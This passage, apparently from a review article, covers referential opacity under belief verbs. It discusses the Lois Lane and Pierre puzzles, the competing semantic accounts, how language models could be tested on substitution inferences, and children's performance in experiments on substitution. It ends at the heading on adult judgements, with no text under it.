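# Referential opacity under belief verbs in language models

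## What it means for substitution to fail under a belief verb

Replacing a name with another name for the same thing usually keeps a true sentence true, but in a referentially opaque position it can make the sentence false. The clause after "believes" is the standard example, since a person may believe something about a man under one of his names but not under another. Gottlob Frege raised the problem in 1892, and W. V. Quine later named it referential opacity. Language models routinely process and produce belief reports, and researchers have begun to ask whether the models handle the names in these reports as a careful reader would.

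### The Lois Lane inference

Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with the Superman story, which they treat as fact. Lois Lane works with a reporter, Clark Kent, and admires a flying hero, Superman, without knowing that they are the same man. The left-hand inference below comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*, and the right-hand one is the same inference without the belief verb.

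| | With "believes" | Without "believes" |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Superman is Clark Kent. | Superman is Clark Kent. |
| Second premise | Lois believes that Superman can fly. | Superman can fly. |
| Conclusion | Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly. | Clark Kent can fly. |

The inference without "believes" is valid: if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true as well. The inference with "believes" seems to lead from two truths to a falsehood, because Lois would laugh at the suggestion that her colleague can fly. (Some philosophers hold that this inference is valid too and that its conclusion only sounds false.)

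Lois's ignorance of the first premise explains why she never draws the conclusion herself. But it does not identify a fault in the argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because neither premise is about what Lois knows. The substitution rule would even imply that she is not ignorant. Lois surely realises that Superman is Superman, so if we replace the second "Superman" with "Clark Kent", she realises that Superman is Clark Kent.

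That rule often goes by the name of Leibniz's law, a label that covers two different claims. One is about things: if x is y, every property of x is also a property of y. The other is about sentences, and it is the rule of substitution. Let φ(t) stand for a sentence that contains the term t. Then:

$$t_1 = t_2,\quad \varphi(t_1)\quad \therefore\quad \varphi(t_2)$$

The claim about things supports the rule about sentences only where the sentence ascribes a property to the object and the name serves only to pick out that object. Quine (1943), in *Notes on Existence and Necessity*, gave examples in which the name does more. Cicero and Tully are the same Roman, but "Cicero" has six letters and "Tully" does not, because the claim is about a word. His other example is closer to belief. The painter Barbarelli was called "Giorgione", roughly "Big George", so the sentence "Giorgione was so-called because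 of his size" is true, but it becomes false if "Barbarelli" replaces "Giorgione". The sentence is about a man, yet "so-called" also depends on the name just used. Quine separated these two uses of the name by rewriting the sentence as "Giorgione was called 'Giorgione' because of his size". Replacing the first occurrence with "Barbarelli" keeps the sentence true, but replacing the second makes it false.

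### Opaque contexts, sense and reference

Quine's 1943 paper described names in contexts where substitution fails as not "purely designative", but it had no term for the contexts themselves. In *From a Logical Point of View* (1953), he called them referentially opaque. Suppose Philip is unaware that Tully denounced Catiline. He may still know that Cicero, the same man, did, so "is unaware that" is opaque. By contrast, "Crassus heard Tully denounce Catiline" relates three men to one another whatever anyone calls them, so the position of "Tully" is referentially transparent. Quine later made the contrast exact in *Word and Object*, with a definition reproduced in a University of Washington lecture handout. A way of embedding one sentence in another is transparent if every term that serves purely to refer in the smaller sentence still does so in the larger one.

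Quine's list of opaque contexts also includes "knows that", "says that" and "doubts that". "Knows" is a factive verb, meaning that the clause after it must be true if the whole report is true. If Lois knows that Superman can fly, then Superman can fly, but it still does not seem to follow that she knows that Clark Kent can fly. Opacity therefore does not depend on the possibility that the believer is wrong.

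Substitution fails for names in the clause after "believes", but it still works for the subject of the verb. If Lois is the best reporter on the paper, then "Lois believes that Superman can fly" entails that the best reporter on the paper believes that Superman can fly.

Frege explained the difference by distinguishing an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it indicates that thing. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to the planet Venus, but people first applied them by different criteria and needed astronomy to establish that they name one planet. A sense of this kind corresponds to a mode of presentation, the way a thinker identifies an object. Lois, for example, identifies the same man as the hero in the cape and as the reporter at the next desk. Frege held that under a belief verb, a name refers to its usual sense instead of its usual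 object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* points out that this lets Frege keep the rule of substitution without exception, because "Superman" and "Clark Kent" no longer refer to the same thing after "Lois believes that".

Substitution fails in more cases under belief verbs than under "necessarily", which Quine also counted as opaque. Suppose, as astronomers did when he wrote, that there are nine planets. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, but the number of planets is not, since there could have been six. "Nine" and "the number of planets" have the same extension, which is what they pick out in fact, but different intensions, the rules that fix what they pick out in each possible situation. This difference explains why the swap fails after "necessarily", but not why it fails in the case of Lois. Saul Kripke argued in 1972 that a proper name picks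 out the same object in every possible situation. If he was right, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same intension, and an account that uses only extensions and intensions cannot distinguish Lois's two beliefs. Philosophers call a context hyperintensional when even expressions with the same intension cannot always replace each other in it.

### Two readings of one report

A belief report does not always identify the object the way the believer does. Someone who points at Clark Kent and says "Lois believes that he can fly" may be saying something true, though Lois would never say that Clark Kent can fly. Philosophers describe this as an ambiguity in sentences such as "Lois believes that Superman can fly".

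Replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" in "Lois believes that Superman can fly" makes the sentence false only on its de dicto reading. On that reading, the name reflects how Lois herself thinks of the man, and she has no belief that she would express with "Clark Kent" and "can fly". On the de re reading, the name only fixes which man the belief is about, so the sentence means that Superman is someone whom Lois believes to be able to fly. This remains true after the replacement, because Clark Kent is the man she has watched flying.

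The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* defines a sentence as semantically de re if and only if swapping co-referring terms preserves its truth. In its example, Sally watches a man laughing across a room and thinks that he is happy. The man is her brother, though she does not realise it. It is true of her brother that Sally believes he is happy, but it does not seem right to say that Sally believes that her brother is happy.

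Quine's best-known case, from *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), shows that the de re reading leaves out how a believer identifies the person the belief is about. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes he is a spy. Ralph has also seen a respectable grey-haired man at the beach, and believes he is not a spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. Read de re, "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy" and "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy" are both true. Ralph is not contradicting himself, but the reports don't explain why, because they omit his two ways of identifying Ortcutt.

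English seldom marks whether a speaker intends a belief report de re or de dicto, so a person or model that accepts the Lois Lane inference may have taken both reports de re. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the de dicto reading as the usual one and suggests that people switch to the de re reading when coaxed ("look, she does believe it, she just wouldn't say it like that"). A good test question therefore has to make clear that it is about Lois's own point of view.

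### Three mistakes that can look alike

Suppose a language model is given a story in which Lois does not know that Clark Kent is Superman, but her colleague Jimmy does. The model is then asked whether Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly. The answer "yes" is wrong on the de dicto reading, but at least three mistakes can produce it, so the answer alone does not show which one occurred.

When a model says that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly, it may be treating "believes p" as simply "p". Clark Kent can fly, so the model would be answering a question about the world instead of one about Lois's beliefs. This mistake doesn't depend on names. The model would make the same mistake if Lois believed the office was locked, the office was actually open, and the model concluded that it was locked.

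Or the model may have mixed up two believers and credited Lois with Jimmy's belief that Clark Kent can fly. This mistake doesn't depend on the names either, so any story in which two people disagree would expose it.

Swapping co-referring names is a different error, and the only one that concerns referential opacity. A model that makes it has distinguished Lois's beliefs from the facts and from Jimmy's beliefs. It starts from her belief that Superman can fly, but replaces "Superman" with "Clark Kent" because they are the same man in the story.

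In a better story, Lois wrongly believes that Superman is in Paris, and the text states that he is in Metropolis and that nobody shares her belief. If the model answers that Lois believes that Clark Kent is in Paris, it cannot have taken the answer from the facts or from another character's beliefs. Asking whether Clark Kent really is in Paris would then show whether the model has ignored the verb "believes".

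Such tests also need cases in which the substitution is valid. A model that rejected every inference containing "believes" would be right about the Lois Lane inference, but it would not be distinguishing valid substitutions from invalid ones. It would wrongly reject replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" in "Superman is someone whom Lois believes to be able to fly", and replacing the subject of "believes" with another name for the same person.

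### How researchers examine a language model

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every vector using information from the vectors at other positions. "Superman" starts with the same vector in "Superman can fly" and "Lois believes that Superman can fly", apart from information about its position. After a few layers, the two vectors also differ in other ways, because the second now includes information from "Lois" and "believes". In models of the GPT family, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions, while models of the BERT family use the words on both sides. A GPT-style model uses the vector at the last position to calculate a probability for every possible next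 token, and it generates text by choosing one token at a time. The vectors computed between the input and this output are called the model's internal states, or representations.

Researchers can study a model's output or its internal states. To study the output, they often use natural language inference (NLI), in which a system decides how a premise and a hypothesis are related. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced a widely used collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or, if the sentences are independent of each other, neutral. The labels rest on human judgements, which do not always agree. For one hypothesis, about a happy woman in a fairy costume, three of the five judgements were neutral, one was entailment and one was contradiction.

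The Lois Lane inference fits this format if its two premises are combined into one premise and its conclusion is used as the hypothesis. On the de dicto reading the right label is neutral, because the conclusion does not follow from the premises but could still be true. "Contradiction" would be wrong because the premises do not state that Lois is unaware of the identity, and even if she were, she might still think that both men can fly.

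To study internal states, researchers often use a probe. *In-Context Probing* (2023) describes probes as light-weight classifiers that predict a property of interest from a model's representations. In the notation of Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the model f turns a sentence x into a representation f<sub>l</sub>(x) at layer l, and the probe g learns to map that representation to a property z:

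$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto z$$

Here, z might be "opaque" or "transparent". The researcher runs sentences with known labels through the model and trains the probe g on the resulting vectors. The model stays frozen during this training, as *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) explains, so the probe can use only what the vectors already contain. If g then labels new sentences correctly, z can be recovered from the vectors. This conclusion is weaker when the probe has many parameters. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) repeats a common warning that a large probe may learn the task by itself, so its high score would reflect the probe more than the model. Even a small, accurate probe does not show whether the model uses the information when it produces an answer.

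In a typical false-belief task, a test from developmental psychology, a boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. The experimenter asks where the boy will look for it. The correct answer is the cupboard, because he still believes the chocolate is there. The test-taker must distinguish what the boy believes from what is true and, in versions with several characters, what each character believes. However, the chocolate goes by one name throughout, so a child or a model can pass without deciding whether a second name may replace the first. A high score on false-belief tasks is therefore at best indirect evidence about opacity.

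Whether a language model gives the right verdict and whether it represents the believer's mode of presentation are separate questions. The right verdict is to reject the swap where the report is de dicto and allow it where the position is transparent. Representing the mode of presentation means having internal states that distinguish Lois thinking of the man as the hero from Lois thinking of him as the reporter. A model could learn from text not to swap names after "believes" yet retain nothing about how Lois identifies anyone, or it could retain the distinction and fail to use it when it answers. Finding different vectors for "Superman" and "Clark Kent" wouldn't show that the model represents the distinction, since any two names begin with different vectors. The difference would have to depend on the believer, appearing for Lois, who thinks the names belong to two men, and being absent or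 much weaker for Jimmy, who knows they belong to one.

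## Which answer to a substitution question is correct

Philosophers disagree about when substitution under "believes" is valid, so a test of language models has no agreed answer key. Some hold that "Lois believes Superman can fly" entails "Lois believes Clark Kent can fly". If they are right, a model that accepts this inference is correct. Most of the dispute is about what a name contributes to the meaning of a belief report, so the correct answer is less disputed for test items that substitute other kinds of expression.

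### What possible-worlds semantics predicts

Formal semantics often treats the content of a belief as a set of possible worlds, where a world is a complete way that things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Jaakko Hintikka, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis as the foremost defenders of this approach. To apply it to a belief report, collect all the worlds that fit everything Ann believes and call that set B<sub>Ann</sub>. The rule for "believes" is then:

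$$\text{Ann believes that } p \iff p \text{ is true at every } w \in B_{\text{Ann}}$$

Suppose Ann believes that Yuri Gagarin was Soviet, but wrongly thinks that the American Alan Shepard was the first person in space. Gagarin was the first. Does "Ann believes that Gagarin was Soviet" entail "Ann believes that the first person in space was Soviet"?

1. Gagarin is Soviet in every world in B<sub>Ann</sub>, so the premise is true.
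2. "The first person in space" picks out whoever flew first in the world in question. In the actual world that is Gagarin, but in each of Ann's worlds it is Shepard.
3. Shepard is American in Ann's worlds, so "the first person in space was Soviet" is false in them, and so is the conclusion.

The name and the description refer to the same individual in the actual world, but the truth of the report depends on the worlds compatible with Ann's beliefs, where they refer to different individuals. Substituting one for the other is therefore invalid under this semantics.

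Two names give a different result if Kripke is right that a name picks out the same object in every possible world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with Jupiter. When we say that Jupiter might never have formed, we are talking about Jupiter itself, even though it is missing from the worlds we describe. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" work this way, the derivation runs as follows.

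1. The two names pick out one man in the actual world.
2. Each name picks out that same man in every other world, so the names never come apart.
3. "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" are therefore true in exactly the same worlds.
4. If the sentence with "Superman" is true throughout B<sub>Lois</sub>, so is the sentence with "Clark Kent". Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

So the inference that most people reject is valid under the standard semantics. The semantics has a similar problem with mathematics, where every truth holds in all possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that, under this semantics, anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 also believes that arithmetic is incomplete, a theorem that most five-year-olds cannot entertain.

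In *Intensional Models for the Theory of Types*, Muskens reviews several ways of drawing finer distinctions. One is to represent a meaning as a tree with an intension at each node. This separates the two mathematical truths, which have different parts, but it cannot separate "Superman can fly" from "Clark Kent can fly" if the names share an intension, because the trees then match node for node. Another is to add impossible worlds, where the laws of logic may fail. This would separate the two sentences about Superman only if he and Clark Kent are different people in some of the added worlds. Such changes allow for the intuitive verdict on names, but a separate argument is needed to support it.

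### Whether a name contributes more than its bearer

Fregeans argue from how we normally find out what people believe. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, calls the underlying rule the disquotational principle: if a normal speaker of English sincerely assents to a sentence after reflection, she believes what it expresses. Lois assents to "Superman can fly" and to "Clark Kent cannot fly". If the names were interchangeable, she would believe a proposition and its negation, which would make her irrational. But no amount of logical skill would help her, because she doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman.

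A stronger version of the argument adds that a speaker who is not reticent and still does not assent to a sentence does not believe what it says. Lois does not assent to "Clark Kent can fly", so she does not believe that Clark Kent can fly. But replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" in the report that she believes Superman can fly would imply that she does, and we would then contradict ourselves in describing her. Fregeans conclude that the names contribute different modes of presentation, so for them the correct label for the Lois Lane inference is neutral.

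Their account has trouble with reports that do not match the believer's point of view. If Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", the word "I" doesn't show how Alice thinks of him. It is also hard to find one mode of presentation for "Many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem", since they may all think of him differently. Kripke also points out that many people could describe both Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann only as a leading physicist, yet can wonder whether these are two physicists or one. A difference between the descriptions they attach to the two names can't explain this.

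Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames hold that a name contributes only its bearer to the proposition expressed, even in a belief report. "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" then expresses the same proposition as the report with "Superman", so it is true. It seems false because it misleadingly suggests that Lois would accept the sentence "Clark Kent can fly". The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it with "John is sober today", said of a man who is always sober, which is true but suggests that John sometimes drinks.

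Philosophers of this school answer the Fregean arguments by distinguishing what someone believes from how she believes it. Lois can believe a proposition in a "Superman" way and reject it in a "Clark Kent" way, and she would be irrational only if she accepted and rejected it in the same way. Her refusal to accept one sentence therefore doesn't show that she lacks the belief. On this view, the correct label is entailment, whether or not Lois knows that Clark Kent is Superman.

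This view faces serious objections. Hearers normally recover a suggestion by noticing the gap between what a speaker says and what she means, but ordinary speakers don't realise that the two reports about Lois have the same literal meaning. The reports also lead us to expect different behaviour. If we heard that Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong, we would expect her to ask him to move heavy boxes in the office, but she never does. Worse, if she believes that Superman is stronger than Clark Kent, it follows on this view that she believes that Superman is stronger than Superman. Salmon replies that this is different from believing that Superman is stronger than himself.

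Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, agree that a name contributes only its bearer but keep the ordinary verdict on Lois. They hold that a belief report is also about the believer's notion of the object, although no word stands for that notion. Similarly, "It's raining" is about a place that the speaker doesn't mention. "Lois believes that Superman can fly" tacitly refers to her notion of the hero, whereas the report with "Clark Kent" normally refers to her notion of the reporter. The two reports can therefore differ in truth value, so the correct label is "neutral".

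Context determines which notion a speaker has in mind, so the same words could deserve a different label in another conversation. Critics object that no word in the sentence stands for this notion. If a sentence can be about things that none of its parts contributes, it is hard to separate its content from what the speaker merely hints at.

For a test of language models, "neutral" is still the better label for the Lois example. NLI labels record what people judge to follow, and Salmon and Soames accept that people will reject this inference, disputing only whether they are right to. A model that answers "neutral" matches the judgement that all three accounts are meant to explain, though its answer does not show which account is true. Experiments would have to establish how reliably ordinary people make this judgement. The dispute also concerns only names. Kripke notes that the view that a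 name contributes only its bearer does not imply that co-referring descriptions are interchangeable, which is one reason to build a model test from descriptions.

### Pierre and Paderewski

Kripke argued that substitution might not be the source of the trouble. In his example, Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a distant city and says sincerely, "Londres est jolie". By the disquotational principle and ordinary translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty. He later moves to an unattractive part of London and learns English by talking to his neighbours. He never discovers that this is the city he calls "Londres", and he assents to "London is not pretty". So he also believes that London is not pretty.

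Both reports are hard to give up. Pierre has not changed his mind about anything he said in French, so he still seems to believe that London is pretty. As for the English report, suppose that an electric shock wiped out his French and his memories of France. He would then be just like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty, and losing memories surely can't give him a new belief. But if we accept both reports, we have to say that Pierre contradicts himself in a way that even a brilliant logician in his position could not detect.

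Kripke compares the argument against the substitution rule to a faulty refutation in mathematics. Suppose someone derives a contradiction from a hypothesis in topology using a principle of set theory that later turns out to be inconsistent by itself. The derivation then no longer counts against the hypothesis. Likewise, if our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs leads to contradictions without the substitution rule, the contradiction about Lois does not refute the rule.

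Kripke's Paderewski case uses only one name in one language, so it avoids the possible objection that translating "Londres" as "London" is really a swap of names. Peter has heard of a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski, and he wrongly takes them for two people. He would say that Paderewski the pianist had musical talent and that Paderewski the politician had none. The puzzle is whether he believes that Paderewski had musical talent.

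Philosophers have answered in different ways. Crimmins and Perry hold that the two reports about Pierre can tacitly refer to different notions, so both can be true. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, held that the case refutes a simple analysis of belief sentences. According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, he thought both reports are true, although Pierre believes neither the proposition that London is pretty nor the proposition that it is not.

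A plain yes-or-no question about Peter therefore has no agreed answer, and a test should not score that question. The test could instead ask what Peter would say about "Paderewski the pianist". This item is harder to pass with a shortcut because it uses only one name, so a model that has only learned not to swap different names after "believes" could not rely on that rule.

### Resistance without a belief verb

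In 1997 Jennifer Saul pointed out that people also resist substitution in sentences that report no mental state. "Clark Kent went into the phone booth and Superman came out" could apparently be true while "Clark Kent went into the phone booth and Clark Kent came out" is false. Many people react this way even though they know Superman is Clark Kent. Saul used such sentences to challenge critics of Salmon and Soames, since anyone who trusts the intuition about Lois needs to explain why the intuition about the phone booth deserves less trust.

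Some philosophers accept the phone-booth intuition. Graeme Forbes and Joseph Moore proposed that the sentences can be about aspects of the man, such as Superman in his cape. Alex Barber held that speakers only imply something of this kind. Braun and Saul (2002) reject both explanations in *Simple Sentences, Substitutions, and Mistaken Evaluations*. They imagine Lois telling her friend Myrtle that Superman leaps more tall buildings than Clark Kent. Lois doesn't know that they are the same man, so she can't be stating or implying anything about two aspects of him, yet readers still judge her remark true.

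Braun and Saul think that these readers understand the sentence but evaluate it wrongly. They suggest that people keep two pools of information about the man, one for each name, and consult them separately. They compare this with a known error in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah's ark. They say that the detailed psychology is speculative and needs experiments.

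A language model might make a similar mistake. If its training texts mention flying far more often near "Superman" than near "Clark Kent", it could reject "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" because of that association alone. Every item with a belief verb therefore needs a control with the same names and predicate but no belief verb. For the Lois Lane inference, the control is the valid version without "believes", which concludes that Clark Kent can fly. Only a higher rejection rate with the verb than without it would be evidence that the model is sensitive to "believes".

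The control should also have the same number of names as the belief item. Braun and Saul suspect that two different names in one sentence make readers presume there are two people, which would explain why readers resist the phone-booth sentence more than a sentence with a single name. So a belief item about whether Superman is stronger than Clark Kent needs a control with both names in the same places. The identity premise should also appear in the same place in both items, because people are probably more willing to accept the swap when they read the premise just before or after it.

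The choice of names also matters. Wieckowski (2008), in *Substitution Puzzles and Substitutional Semantics*, objects that "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to nobody, so they cannot refer to the same person. Names of real people, such as his examples "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", avoid this objection.

Replacing the subject of "believes" with another term for the same person should preserve truth, but even this can seem to fail. In a case from Mark Richard, Sally is on the phone to Bill when she sees a steamroller heading for a man in a phone booth. She waves to warn him, without realising that he is Bill. Bill tells her that someone is waving at him and believes that he is in danger. Sally can agree that the person waving at Bill believes that Bill is in danger, but she would deny that she believes it, because she doesn't know that she is that person. A test that uses subject swaps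 as valid controls should therefore have a narrator who states who the believer is.

### The labels

Saying that a conclusion does not follow is weaker than saying that Lois lacks the belief, and that in turn is weaker than saying that she believes the opposite. Let Γ stand for the premises, p for "Clark Kent can fly" and B for "Lois believes that". Read de dicto, these are three different claims:

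$$\Gamma \not\models Bp \qquad\qquad \Gamma \models \neg Bp \qquad\qquad \Gamma \models B\neg p$$

The Lois Lane premises show only that "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" does not follow from them, and adding that Lois is unaware of the identity would not change this. To justify "Lois does not believe that Clark Kent can fly", a story needs a further premise, for instance that she sincerely denies it. Even a refusal to assent may not amount to disbelief. In one version of Kripke's story, Pierre has seen so little of London that he declines to judge whether it is pretty.

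A model can therefore go too far in rejecting a substitution. If it answers "contradiction" when the label is "neutral", it treats an unsupported conclusion as false. A yes-or-no format hides this error because "no" may mean either that the conclusion does not follow or that Lois lacks the belief.

A model also blocks too much if it rejects the swap for a believer who knows the identity. Jimmy believes that Superman can fly and knows that Superman is Clark Kent, which together entail that Clark Kent can fly. On a Fregean view, it follows that Jimmy believes this conclusion only if we also assume closure, the principle that people believe whatever their beliefs together entail. Nobody draws every consequence of their beliefs, but this one takes a single obvious step.

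The table gives the labels for replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" when the premises state that they are the same person. In the de re row, the replacement preserves truth by definition, because it only turns "Superman is someone whom Lois believes to be able to fly" into the same sentence about Clark Kent.

| Case | Fregean views | Salmon and Soames | Crimmins and Perry | Label for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
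| The believer does not know the identity | Neutral | Entailment | Neutral, if the report is about her way of thinking | Neutral |
| The believer knows the identity | Entailment, given closure | Entailment | Entailment, given closure | Entailment, if the test assumes closure |
| The text does not say whether the believer knows | Neutral | Entailment | Neutral, if the report is about her way of thinking | Neutral |
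| The report is explicitly de re | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |

The label is most open to dispute when the text does not say what the believer knows. A reader may assume that she knows what the narrator has just stated, or may read the report de re, and either makes "entailment" a reasonable answer.

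## How children and adults judge substitutions in belief reports

Developmental psychologists have tested children on substitution since 1987, when James Russell asked whether they accept it in reports of what a character is thinking. Many children pass false-belief tasks at four or five, but in the early experiments children kept making mistakes about substitution until six or seven. Later researchers found no such delay with a simpler task. Children's answers also depended heavily on the question, so there is no single human score to compare with a language model's.

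### A die that is also an eraser

*Children's mental representation of referential relations* (Apperly, 1998) describes one of Russell's stories, in which someone steals George's watch and George doesn't see the thief. The child learns that the thief has curly red hair, then has to judge whether George could have thought "I must find the man with the curly red hair". The right answer is no, but children got such questions wrong 87.5% of the time at age five and about half the time at seven. Nearly all of them knew that George didn't know what the thief's hair looked like.

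Some of the children in Russell's study also rejected valid substitutions. If the thief has curly red hair and George was standing next to the thief, then George was standing next to a man with curly red hair, whether he knew it or not. On questions of this kind, which involve no mental state, the error rate was 35% at age five and 15% at seven.

Russell's questions contained up to four embedded clauses, so Apperly tried shorter ones. He later published two of his thesis experiments in a paper with E. J. Robinson. The first went as follows.

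1. The experimenter shows the child a rubber die in a box, and the child calls it a die.
2. The child feels the die and learns that it also works as an eraser.
3. A puppet called Heinz looks into the box but does not touch the die, so he knows the object only as a die.
4. The experimenter closes the box and asks one of two questions. The identity question is whether Heinz knows that the die is an eraser. The substitution question is whether Heinz knows that there is an eraser in the box. The correct answer to both is "no".

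A second item used a ball that was secretly a present for Heinz. Every child also did a false-belief task with a box that had a teddy on the outside and a plastic horse inside. The child had to say what Heinz would think was in the box before he opened it. The table shows how many children answered correctly. The groups had average ages of four years three months and five years four months. Each child heard only identity questions or only substitution questions.

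| Question | Four-year-olds | Five-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, die and eraser | 6 of 13 | 14 of 21 |
| Identity, ball and present | 3 of 13 | 15 of 21 |
| Substitution, die and eraser | 2 of 13 | 3 of 22 |
| Substitution, ball and present | 1 of 13 | 4 of 22 |
| False belief | 10 of 26 | 33 of 43 |

The five-year-olds did about as well on the identity question as on the false-belief task, but few passed the substitution question. In a second experiment, 47 children aged five and a half to seven heard both questions about each object. On Apperly's two items, 84% and 95% passed the identity question, but only 45% and 57% passed the substitution question. The same children did worse on substitution in two of Russell's stories, where 30% and 36% passed, so simpler wording helped but left a large gap between the two questions.

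The gap might only reflect how children understood the substitution question. On a de re reading, the question is whether Heinz knows that the box contains a certain object, which happens to be an eraser. He does, so "yes" is correct. The answer to the identity question is "no" on either reading, because Heinz doesn't know that the object is an eraser. A child who read every question de re would therefore pass the identity question and fail the substitution question, as most five-year-olds did.

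Apperly's third experiment avoided this ambiguity by asking children to predict what Heinz would do. Heinz looks into two boxes, one holding an ordinary eraser and the other the die, without touching either object. He then needs an eraser to change a pencil drawing, and the child says which box he will go to. The correct answer is the box with the ordinary eraser, and a child who guesses has a 50% chance of being right.

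All 37 six-year-olds said that Heinz did not know that the die was an eraser, yet only 24 sent him to the right box. 20 answered correctly on a matching item about a ball with a bell hidden inside. Of these children, 34 passed the false-belief task with the teddy box. The 54 five-year-olds did no better than chance on either item, although 47 passed the false-belief task. Asking the identity question first made no significant difference, so the children had probably not just forgotten what Heinz knew.

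### A simpler task without the delay

Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed*, objected that Apperly's search task contains two erasers. When the experimenter says that Heinz wants "an eraser", the child has to work out which of the two he could have in mind, and even adults often find this kind of problem difficult. The child also has to remember two objects and their locations.

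One task uses a single object. A puppet called Susi watches the experimenter put a toy bunny into box 1 and then leaves. The experimenter turns the toy inside out, which makes it a carrot, and puts it back in box 1. Susi returns and sees the carrot moved to box 2. The child is asked where Susi will look for her bunny. The correct answer is box 1, because Susi doesn't know that the carrot is the bunny.

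Twenty children aged four and five did this version of the task. Fourteen answered correctly on the first trial, and 15 passed a standard false-belief task. But the children may have thought of the toy as two things, a carrot and a bunny inside it. A further experiment, with 26 children aged three to five, therefore used a pen that was also a rattle, and a toy figure, Peter, whom nobody could recognise in his firefighter's uniform. The children again did about as well on these tasks as on false-belief tasks. Their scores on the two kinds of task correlated at about 0.8, even after the researchers adjusted for age and vocabulary.

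Rakoczy and colleagues concluded that children begin to understand false beliefs and substitution together, at about four or five. Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy later gave 84 children aged three to six closely matched false-belief tasks (*Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind*, 2018). The children did equally well whether or not the task depended on how the character identified the object.

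### Children who keep the descriptions apart too often

A child could pass Rakoczy's task without considering whether Susi knows that the bunny is the carrot, just by assuming that nothing Susi learns about "the carrot" affects what she thinks about "the bunny". Perner, Huemer and Leahy (2015) tested for this in *Mental files and belief* with 51 children, using a ball that was also a rattle. In their new condition, Susi learns that the ball is a rattle before the experimenter moves "the rattle", hidden in his hands, to box 2, so she should now look for the ball there.

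Many children who passed the original version got this one wrong and said she would look in box 1. The mistake was typical of children who passed an ordinary false-belief question but failed a second-order one, which is about what someone believes about a belief. In the second-order question, the experimenter moves Susi's marble while she is away, and the child has to say how Susi would answer if asked whether she knows where it is. Susi would say "yes", because she thinks she knows.

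The counts from a control condition in Rakoczy's first experiment, though small, are consistent with this result. In this condition, Susi saw the experimenter turn the toy inside out, so she knew that the bunny and the carrot were one object. Five of the ten children who passed the false-belief task gave the wrong answer on the first such trial, compared with two of the ten who failed it, perhaps because children who ignore beliefs point to where the toy really is.

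Perner and colleagues explain the errors by proposing that children keep a mental file for each way of identifying an object, and a separate set of files for what another person thinks. Children who pass first-order but not yet second-order false-belief tasks give Susi a "ball" file and a "rattle" file but do not link them. When the rattle moves, they update only her "rattle" file, so her "ball" file still lists box 1 as the location. Box 1 is the right answer only if Susi doesn't know that the ball and the rattle are the same object. On this account, Rakoczy's task is a variant of the ordinary false-belief task, which would also explain why scores on the two correlate strongly.

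The same theory also accounts for Apperly's search task. Heinz sees the die, which the child already knows is an eraser, so the child wrongly attributes an "eraser" file for it to him. The child now attributes two "eraser" files to Heinz, one for each box, and picks between them at random. The child can still say that Heinz doesn't know that the die is an eraser, because that fact is missing from his "die" file.

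If this is right, the difficulty should disappear when the child has no reason to give Heinz the extra file. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, tested this with 129 children aged about three to seven. Heinz either saw the die or only heard that "a die" was in the box, either before or after the child learned that the die was an eraser. Each child did all four combinations. Of the 70 children who passed at least one first-order false-belief question but no second-order one, only 47% predicted Heinz's search correctly when he saw the die after they had learned it was an eraser, as in Apperly's version. At least 73% predicted it correctly in each of the other three conditions.

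The ambiguity of "an eraser" is unlikely to have caused the errors, since the phrase was equally ambiguous in all four conditions. The results are also evidence against Apperly's explanation that children fail because they cannot represent someone's knowledge of an object as partial. Heinz's knowledge was partial in every condition, but most of these children succeeded in three of them.

The two research groups also disagree about whether it matters what the character doesn't know. In *Opacity and Discourse Referents*, Sprung, Perner and Mitchell (2007) found that when a character was unaware only of a property of an object, such as its colour, children did as well as they did on first-order false-belief questions. They did much worse when the character knew that an object was a dog but not that it was also an eraser, and found this about as hard as questions about higher-order beliefs. Rakoczy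 and colleagues found no such difference when they compared a sock that was red on one side and blue on the other with the toy that was both a bunny and a carrot.

The evidence supports a position between the two camps. Many four- and five-year-olds can predict what someone will do when that person knows an object under only one description. But the results from Perner's group suggest that children don't reliably consider whether the person knows that two descriptions refer to the same object until about age six, when they start to pass second-order tasks.

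### Adult judgements

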